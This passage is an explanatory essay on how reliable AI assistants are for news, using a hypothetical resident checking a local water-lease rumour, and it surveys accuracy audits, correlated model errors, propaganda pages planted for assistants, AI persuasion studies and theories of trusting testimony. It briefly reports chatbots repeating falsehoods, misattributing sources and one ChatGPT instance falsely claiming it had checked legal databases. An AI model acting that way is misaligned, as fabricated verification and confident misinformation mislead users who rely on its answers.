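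## How reliable are AI assistants on the news?

Whether Beth's neighbours would have much to blame her for depends on how often AI assistants get the news wrong. Researchers, broadcasters and fact-checkers have measured this several times and found failure rates from about one answer in twenty to nine in ten. The rates differ mostly because the studies asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

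### Who gets news from assistants

Each week, 10% of people now use AI chatbots for news. Only 1% call AI their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 *Digital News Report*. Over the past year, use grew mainly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. It stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom, according to Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

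These figures cover only chatbots that people choose to open. Google also puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its ordinary search results, and says more than 2 billion people see them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those worded as questions. Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realise AI wrote the answer.

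Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust news in general. Among chatbot users, 44% trust it, compared with 17% of everyone else. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to try them, so the gap does not show that using them builds trust. A third of those who use chatbots for news also ask them whether a news source is reliable, and this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom.

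Few readers check the sources behind an AI answer. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source. Among all respondents, most of whom never use chatbots for news, the figure was 4%. These are self-reports, so faulty memory or a wish to seem careful may have affected them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing records from 900 American adults and found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits. The survey and browsing figures are not strictly comparable, because someone asking a chatbot about the news may be more curious than someone searching for a recipe. Still, Beth seems to have done what most people do when she read the answer without clicking the link.

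### How an assistant answers a news question

Developers train the language model behind an assistant on text that ends at a cut-off date, so the model contains nothing about last week's board meeting. To answer questions about recent events, it has to write a search query. The company's search system returns pages, and the model reads a few of them and writes a summary with links. Errors can enter at any of these steps.

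Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much chatbots' accuracy on recent news depends on web search. For two weeks in February 2026, they gave six chatbots 150 new multiple-choice questions a day, 2,100 in all, about details in stories that six BBC regional services had just published. On the questions about the United States and Canada, the chatbots were right 89–97% of the time with web search and 51–61% without it. Guessing among the five options would have been right 20% of the time.

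Some pages never reach the model because their owners forbid it. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore the restriction. Grok 4 cited BBC pages in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited none. A reader who picks a chatbot may therefore be unknowingly choosing whose journalism its answers come from.

Most of the mistakes came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, though all three agreed on only a little over half of them. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the same topic with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes a question in Hindi about the share of the world's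 merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi story gave 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site with the widely quoted figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89–91% in the other five services, and for Hindi questions the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Some answers marked wrong may be true, since the test measured agreement with one article.

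Once a chatbot had the right page, it almost always took the right answer from it. In 8.2% of the errors, the chatbot had replaced what the page said with its own reasoning or prior assumptions. In 1.5%, it had dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as the difference between "proposed" and "enacted". A chatbot that made this mistake about Beth's county would report a proposal to lease the water system as an actual lease. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which public broadcasters compiled from their own tests, gives other examples. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although the page it cited reported that Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join, citing a Canadian story from 2023 that was right when it appeared.

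Finally, the links may not support the text. Xu and colleagues split Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found that the pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. The second figure may be slightly high, because the researchers' software could not always retrieve a whole page. The cited sites were on average more credible than the other first-page search results, but a source's credibility had little to do with whether the claim matched it. So if Beth's answer had linked to a respected newspaper, she would still have had to open the story to know what it said.

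### What the tests found

The largest early test is now mostly of historical interest. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, defined as one that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Results varied between broadcasters, and at Germany's DW, 53% of answers had significant issues and 29% had problems with accuracy. The graders' employers had an interest in the outcome because assistants compete with broadcasters for readers. Grading the broadcasters' own stories by the same standard would have made the 45% easier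 to interpret.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that are already circulating. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten such claims and put each to every chatbot in three ways. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a user trying to produce misinformation. The analysts classify each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, and they count an answer that repeats the claim with a caution as misinformation.

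In August 2025 the ten leading chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero, as companies connected chatbots to the web and had them answer more questions. The remaining responses were debunks, which therefore rose from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also notes that the companies' changes made chatbots more accurate on some prompts. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If the board had not leased the water system, Beth would have been better off with a refusal, which would have left her as doubtful as before.

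NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for eleven chatbots. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) announced another round with the same eleven but gave no overall rate.

AI assistants score much better on plain questions about fresh news. In the February 2026 audit, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of Suzgun and colleagues' questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. In 2022 the best systems managed about 60% on a similar but easier test. The 2026 questions were multiple-choice, however, and people do not normally ask questions that way. Accuracy on one day's questions fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the researchers removed the answer options. The questions also drew on BBC reporting, which is easier to find online than most local papers, so the scores were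 achieved under favourable conditions.

AI assistants did far worse on a test of political questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer could fail this broader standard because its sources were poor, even if everything in it was true.

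NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* compared chatbots with the search engines people used before them. With NewsGuard's help, NPR, the American public radio network, wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 it put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

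To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only outright failures to challenge a false story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often, even though this rule favored search engines, which passed with a single good link even if a reader would have clicked on another. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries did fairly well, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the falsehoods most of the time.

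An assistant may also answer the same question differently from one day to the next, which the results above don't measure. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and some gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Twenty-two questions are too few to show much about how common such inconsistency is, but someone who had asked on a different day might have come away with a different belief.

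### Why the results differ

A chatbot's accuracy can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered real news stories and based questions on the altered versions. One question credited the Heritage Foundation with a figure for how much of Project 2025 the White House had begun or completed, when the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 70% (Grok 4) and 19% (GPT-5) on these, where guessing would give 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The researchers asked each chatbot 100 questions, in English, and designed them to mislead, so the results show how badly answers can go wrong, not how often they do. They still suggest that Beth was wise to ask whether the board had leased the water, because asking why it had might have got her an explanation of something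 that never happened.

Half the questions in NPR's test are leading, as are a third of the prompts in NewsGuard's audits. Another third of NewsGuard's prompts are written as if by someone trying to get misinformation. Both organisations also choose stories because they are false and spreading. A rate of 28% therefore does not mean that 28% of what assistants tell people about the news is false. Google objected to NPR's test, saying that such questions are rare in normal use. That is probably true, but questions about a rumour in one county are also rare.

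Reliability also depends on which version of a chatbot people use. Free accounts often run smaller or older models than paid ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which is older and smaller than its GPT-5, scored 69.0% in the February audit, 16 points below GPT-5. Companies have released newer models since these tests, so the figures for plain questions probably overstate how often the best current assistants are wrong.

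Gemini's results show how much an assistant's measured reliability depends on what counts as failure. In the broadcasters' study it was the worst of four assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. In NewsGuard's audit a few weeks later, according to the technology site The Decoder, it was the second best of ten, repeating falsehoods in 16.67% of cases. Claude did best at 10%, and a chatbot from the company Inflection did worst at 56.67%. Each percentage in that audit is based on 30 answers, so one answer changes a chatbot's score by more than three points. Counting refusals as failures can also change the reported rate. In an audit of June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) announced a failure rate of 40%, but only 28.5% of the 330 answers contained false information, and the other failures were non-responses.

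Answers that repeat a false story but add a caveat are harder to score. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video made to look like the magazine's. Meta AI added in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk, and a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed the story.

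### Do different assistants make the same mistakes?

Beth could ask a second assistant the same question. Its agreement would strongly support the first answer if the two made mistakes independently, but there is much evidence that they do not. In the February audit, chatbots from all four companies gave similar wrong answers to the Hindi questions, which suggests a shared weakness.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes in tests outside the news. When models answered questions on Colombian law wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models more often make the same errors when they are accurate,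 or when they share a developer or underlying design. More accurate models may therefore be less useful for checking one another.

Consulting assistants from different companies may do little to avoid shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using 15 models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. If one model errs 10% of the time and another 5%, both will err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if the better model's errors are all shared. Pairs from different families of models had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another way of reading the models' internal states, that share was slightly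 higher for mixed pairs. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. Gorbett and colleagues also cite research by Kohli, who found that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges.

These experiments used fixed claims and no web search, so they may understate how much two assistants differ when they read different pages. But there may be only one page about the lease. If both assistants find it and it is wrong, both answers will be wrong, however different the models are.

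### Pages planted for assistants to find

People can write web pages specifically for AI assistants to find when they search. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites that NewsGuard says aims to infect AI models. The chatbots repeated the claims or did not respond 24% of the time. Fake outlets are also cheap to produce. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard had identified 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages, with bland names such as "iBusiness Day".

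A year later, NPR tested AI assistants on stories from state propaganda and got more reassuring results. The assistants' answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Such sources still seemed to do some harm, since they appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in answers where it succeeded.

The best defence against inaccurate answers seems to be accurate reporting that the assistant can find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and others also found that fact-checking articles in the training data can greatly improve models' answers. A study in *Nature* found that models answered questions about China's government more favourably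 in Chinese than in English, and that a similar pattern held for other countries with little press freedom. In each case the assistant's answers depended on how much work checking institutions had been able to do.

Most of the research has focused on foreign governments, but using false pages to mislead an AI assistant about a county water system would be far easier than misleading it about a war. Hundreds of reporters cover a war, and their stories compete with the false ones in any search. If nobody else had written about the water system, a company that wanted to lease it would need only a few plausible pages.

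### Who pays for the reporting

Assistants rely on reporters to produce pages worth finding, but may take away some of the readers who pay for that reporting. The best evidence is a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, summarised by Xu and colleagues. AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%, but people were no more satisfied with their searches. Because the experimenters assigned AI Overviews at random, other changes in how people use the web cannot explain the difference.

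Xu and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The estimate, from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), is based on comparisons without random assignment. Wikipedia was the site that chatbots cited most in the February audit. Unlike Wikipedia, most publishers need visitors to see advertisements, and at least half of the pages cited in AI Overviews carry them. In a survey of large publishers, Google traffic over eight weeks in mid-2025 was down by a median of 10% from the year before. The survey cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes, and neither can individual stories such as that of The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic.

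News sites may so far have lost less traffic than other publishers. Google limits its AI summaries on breaking news, and Xu and colleagues saw fewer of them on politically sensitive subjects. But news executives forecast that search traffic will fall by about 43% over three years. Most American newspaper jobs had disappeared before anyone used a chatbot, so assistants did not cause the decline that left Beth's paper with one reporter. They could make it harder to reverse, because if a start-up sent a reporter to the board's meetings, an assistant could tell readers what the reporter found without their visiting the start-up's site.

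### When there is no report to find

Suppose that nobody has written a reliable account of the board's vote. In the February audit, the searches that found nothing useful were mostly about local details, such as incidents in single villages and local administration, and chatbots did worse on local stories in every region. This happened even though the BBC had published a story about every one of those events, whereas nobody has published one about the lease.

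Ideally, an assistant would say when no reliable account exists. The disappearance of non-responses from NewsGuard's audits suggests that assistants may not be good at this. Some treat a lack of coverage as evidence that something did not happen. When a Georgian evaluator in the broadcasters' study asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An assistant that reasoned this way about the lease would infer from the lack of newspaper reports that the board had not leased the water, and would tell Beth this as a finding. That inference fails where coverage is poor.

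An assistant could also answer from the nearest page it found, such as one about a county with a similar name or a proposal that the board dropped two years ago. Or it could repeat the board's own announcement. NewsGuard noted in its June 2025 audit that false claims can spread before accurate reporting exists. In a county without reporters, accurate reporting may never appear. Even a page that looks like local journalism may have been written by AI. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that AI had written about 9% of new articles in whole or in part, mostly at smaller local outlets, which rarely disclosed it. The assistant might then be summarising an AI summary of a press release, and nobody involved would have seen the vote or read the lease.

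Nobody knows how often assistants are wrong in such places. Each of these tests needed a correct answer to grade against, which the graders took from a published story, a fact-check or their own knowledge of the subject. Chatbots scored 51–61% without web search, which gives a rough idea of how they do when they cannot reach a report, but those questions offered five options and often concerned people and events that were already well known. A score of 95% on questions that BBC reporters have already answered gives Beth little idea of how likely an assistant is to be right about her county's water.

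## What can one person check alone?

Beth therefore needs evidence about this one answer, and she has to find it with a phone, a free afternoon and no training as a reporter. Much of the philosophical advice for people in her position goes back to Alvin Goldman, who published the fake-barn example. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to settle the question herself. Since she can't judge their claims, she has to judge the experts. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

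- the arguments each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- how other experts rate the two, including the credentials they have given them
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because she usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as a sign of the first expert's greater expertise. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

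Agreement can also mislead. Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. Goldman shows that their agreement, like copies of a news story, adds no evidence to the guru's word, however reliable he is. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. This is true of someone who found out separately, as another eyewitness would, or who examined the first person's reasons and was prepared to reject them.

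Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, but a novice can seldom look up the record she needs.

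Beth's question is closer to another of Goldman's cases, in which a juror hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror can ask whether each of them was at the scene and how well he sees. Goldman also imagines a woman resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man describes the make and colour of each passing car. She has some reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and finds that he is wearing a blindfold. Beth should likewise ask whether the writer of her page attended the board's meeting or has read the contract.

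### Anderson's test for ordinary citizens

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can decide which scientists to believe by judging their expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. Expertise ranges from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. Honesty is doubtful if the speaker has a conflict of interest, quotes selectively or misrepresents opponents. Epistemic responsibility means answering the objections of people who know the subject.

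A layperson can judge the last of these without understanding the science. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. Anyone can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. If the denier had said that two of the fossils were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have been responding to the evidence.

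Anderson then tells laypeople to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts, and to suspend judgement until there is one. She tried this on global warming, starting from a Google search that led to Wikipedia. She found a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also found a petition against the theory with 31,072 claimed signatories. *Scientific American* had sampled 30 of the signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

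Anderson's own figures show that having a good test is not enough. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans who thought the seriousness of global warming was exaggerated rose from 30% to 48%. She blames this partly on misleading news coverage and partly on people's habit of judging experts by whether their conclusions suit them. In one experiment, participants assessed an author with strong credentials who said that warming was a high risk. Among those with egalitarian and communitarian values, 89% called him a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values.

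### What the tests need from other people

Most of these tests use evidence that somebody else has to produce. For the water lease, they come out roughly as follows:

| Test | Who usually produces the evidence | What Beth has |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and replies | Critics who put objections to the speaker in public | A page that nobody has challenged |
| Agreement | Sources that found out separately | Perhaps other pages that copied the first |
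| Ratings and credentials | Professional bodies and organisations that rate news sites | Probably nothing on a small local site |
| Interests | Reporters, or public registers of who owns what | Her own knowledge of who gains from a lease |
| Track record | People who record which reports proved true | The few stories she could confirm herself |

Beth can do the most on her own when she checks what interests are involved. She can work out without a reporter that the company hopes to profit, or that a candidate for the chairman's seat would like a scandal. But if the company secretly pays for the page, she may need a reporter to find that out.

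The whale example also depends on a palaeontologist. Anderson says that one can fault a speaker for ignoring objections only after someone has made them. If nobody questions the chairman about the lease, he has nothing to dodge and may look more responsible than an official in Anna's county who faces reporters every week. Anderson's search on global warming likewise relied on other people's surveys and a magazine's check on a petition, and nobody has done such work on Beth's county.

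### Why a chatbot is harder to judge

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five common ways of judging a stranger online and argues that none works well for chatbots, so Beth may not be able to judge the assistant itself this way.

One way to judge a claim is to rely on the authority of its source. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot have any authority, because it models how people talk and has no separate model of the things they talk about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked the legal databases, which it could not do.

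Beth can also check whether a writer sounds like an expert. This works for people because someone who learns to write like a physicist usually picks up some physics, but a language model can learn the style without the physics. Judging whether the content is plausible still helps her reject nonsense, such as ChatGPT's answer to Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after James, Popper and Lewis. But a plausible answer from a chatbot gives her less reason to believe it than a person's sincere statement would, because the chatbot may be guessing without any sign of it.

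Beth could also test the assistant on matters she already knows, such as last month's road closures, and trust it on the lease if it gets them right. This is sensible with a human source, since it would be a coincidence if his knowledge ended exactly where hers did. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain one philosophical argument quite well and then get a closely related thesis completely wrong. The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus says that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, and that someone who will read other sources anyway hardly needs the chatbot.

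Some of Magnus's argument is out of date, because he took his examples from a version of ChatGPT that could not look anything up. Beth's assistant searched the web and gave her a link, so it is useful for finding a page to which she can apply Goldman's tests. His doubts about style and about testing a chatbot on familiar subjects have held up better. In the February 2026 audit, chatbots that did well on ordinary questions did far worse when a question contained a false assumption.

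### Convincing answers and true ones

People also find it hard to tell an accurate AI from a persuasive one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In one experiment, the humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

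The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners hardly noticed inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the persuader had made things up.

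An earlier set of experiments found that when extra training or instructions on how to persuade made AI models more persuasive, the models also became less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the instructions up to 27%.

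In both studies the AI was trying to change people's minds, while Beth's assistant was only answering a question, so she need not expect the same loss of accuracy. But the results do count against trusting an answer more because it is detailed. If the assistant had added the length of the lease, the annual payment and the name of the company's director, Beth would probably have found its answer more convincing. Unless she checked those details, they should have made little difference to how much she trusted it.

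### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers spend little time studying an unfamiliar website. They open new tabs to find out what others say about it, a habit called lateral reading. Researchers at Stanford found that historians and undergraduates, who tended to stay on the page, were much easier to fool. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts lateral reading with the checklists that many colleges teach, in which students closely examine the page itself. The page can mislead them. For example, the International Life Sciences Institute has a respectable dot-org address and describes itself as a nonprofit that improves health, but a short search shows that large food companies support it.

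Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested whether schools can teach lateral reading. About 500 students in one city took part, and half of them had six 50-minute lessons within a course on government. According to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, these students did twice as well as before on a test of spotting dubious sites. That is a good improvement for five hours of teaching, but they still earned only half the available points.

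A short reminder can help too. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments in which 5,387 people judged whether a science post in the style of Facebook was valid. Some saw a pop-up recommending lateral reading, and others could double their fee by judging correctly. Both groups used fact-checkers' methods more often. The payment made people more accurate overall, while the pop-up did so only when they didn't know the source. Beth's page is an unfamiliar source, and if she cares about the water system, she has a reason to judge it accurately without being paid.

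But searching can also make things worse. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found across five experiments that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. In a much smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people instead rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the internet. The results are compatible, because a search about COVID-19 turned up plenty of good reporting, while one about an obscure false story may turn up only sites that repeat it.

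Lateral reading is therefore weakest where local reporting has disappeared. If Beth searches for the lease and finds the same claim on three sites, they may all have copied the page she started from. She can still use the method to learn about the original site, such as who owns it or whether it publishes identical stories about forty other counties.

### Are people good at filtering what they hear?

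Some psychologists think people need much less training than this suggests. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their co-authors argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans evolved abilities to filter what others tell them. If listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them. On their account, people check whether a claim fits what they already believe, and whether the speaker is competent and means well. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier adds that propaganda and advertising change far fewer minds than most of us suppose, and that people err more often through stubbornness than gullibility.

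The follow-up to the persuasion experiments gives this view some support, since the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. But the listeners failed to notice inaccurate claims, which counts against the view, at least for subjects they knew little about. People can check a claim against their other beliefs only if some of those beliefs bear on it, and a false report of a lease would fit with everything Beth knows about her county.

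In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that people are vigilant and use tests like Goldman's, but denies that the tests separate those who trust well from those who trust badly. People who reject climate science also look at credentials, but they look to institutions they already trust. They can point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, who sided with them. On Levy's view, the tests extend a person's existing trust to new sources and cannot show whether that trust was well placed.

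Levy also argues that using the tests properly requires expertise that novices lack. For instance, a novice can't tell whether scientists agree for good reasons or merely follow one another without knowing how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. He compares a novice who tries to judge this to a virologist who pronounces on economics. He thinks individuals can do little to improve the situation and that societies should change the environment instead. Societies did this when buyers could no longer know every seller personally, and new rules and trade associations grew up to protect them.

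Levy's argument is strongest where two sides with impressive credentials disagree and one of them is working hard to look respectable. Much of Beth's question is simpler. Whether a vote took place is a matter of fact, and she can read a signed contract without trusting either side's experts. His argument applies again if she wants to know whether the lease is a good deal, because the company's engineers and the chairman's critics may disagree about the cost of replacing pipes, and she could not judge between them.

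In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes a bubble, whose members don't hear certain sources, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned in advance to distrust them. Someone in a bubble needs only to hear what she has been missing, but in an echo chamber, contradiction can strengthen the belief. Suppose Beth belonged to an online group whose leader had warned that the company was paying the county clerk and the newspaper. If the minutes then recorded no lease, she might take that as proof of the cover-up he had predicted. Nguyen thinks such people may reason carefully from the trust they have. To leave, they may have to suspend that trust and start again, which is much easier with the help of an outsider who has earned their confidence.

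### The cost of doubting too much

A person who believes nothing anyone says about the county avoids false beliefs about it but also misses true ones. Warnings about misinformation seem to push people somewhat in this direction. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading stories on social media made people more doubtful of both false and true headlines. Labels on particular false headlines did not make people more doubtful of true ones. For *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation each reduced belief in accurate information as well as false information.

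Whether that trade helps a reader depends on how much of what she reads is false. Suppose that 95 of every 100 reports she sees are true, and that a warning leads her to reject two more false reports and four more true ones. She now makes two more mistakes. If half the reports were false, the same warning might help her. Advice to distrust everything therefore does the most harm to people whose news is still good, such as Anna.

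General distrust also helps people with something to hide. If the board really has leased the water system and wants nobody to object, it benefits when residents dismiss the story as another internet rumor.

### Checking the lease

Beth should open the cited page first, since that takes a minute and may settle the matter. She should check that it concerns her county, that it is recent, and that the board voted to lease the system rather than study the idea. She should then look for any sign of how the writer knows this, and use other sources to find out who runs the site.

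The board's records are better evidence. The clerk writes the minutes, the members usually approve them at a later meeting, and anyone who voted against the lease has a reason to object if the minutes are wrong. Because approval takes time, a lack of published minutes a week after the vote means very little, but an agenda may already be available. Beth can also ask the clerk for the signed lease. State public-records laws usually entitle her to see it. If the page reports a lease but the minutes record a postponement, she should believe the minutes unless a later contract turns up.

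A second source should have its own access to the facts. A board member who opposed the lease, an employee of the water system or a statement from the company to its investors would qualify. Another site with the same wording would not, nor would another assistant that found the same page.

If the page has no named author and the clerk hasn't replied, Beth should suspend judgement but treat a lease as more likely than she did before reading the report.

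How sure she needs to be depends on what she means to do. Suppose acting on a false report would do harm F, and failing to act on a true one would do harm M. Acting is better when the probability of a lease is above F ÷ (F + M). If wrongly accusing the chairman in public would be nineteen times as bad as staying silent about a real lease, she needs to be more than 95% sure. If wasting an evening at the next board meeting would be a quarter as bad as missing the last chance to object, anything above 20% is enough. One weakly checked report might make her 72% sure. In that case she should go to the meeting and ask about the lease, but she shouldn't accuse anyone until she has seen the contract.

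## Which institutions could take over the checking?

Beth can go to one board meeting, but she can't go to all of them, and her neighbours won't learn what she heard unless somebody publishes it. Her county needs an institution that does this work for everyone. To replace what the newspaper used to do, it would have to meet five conditions:

- Coverage: it looks into the events that matter to the people who rely on it, even when few others are interested.
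- Competence: its verdicts are usually right.
- Independence: the people it checks cannot control it through money, ownership or access.
- Power: people who spread falsehoods lose something when it exposes them.
- A visible record: outsiders can see its own errors and judge how common they are.

Newspapers never fully met these conditions. Beth's paper once had a reporter at every board meeting and could embarrass a chairman, but it took advertising from local companies, and nobody counted the mistakes it failed to correct. Holding its possible successors to a higher standard would be unfair.

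### Newsrooms that live on grants and public money

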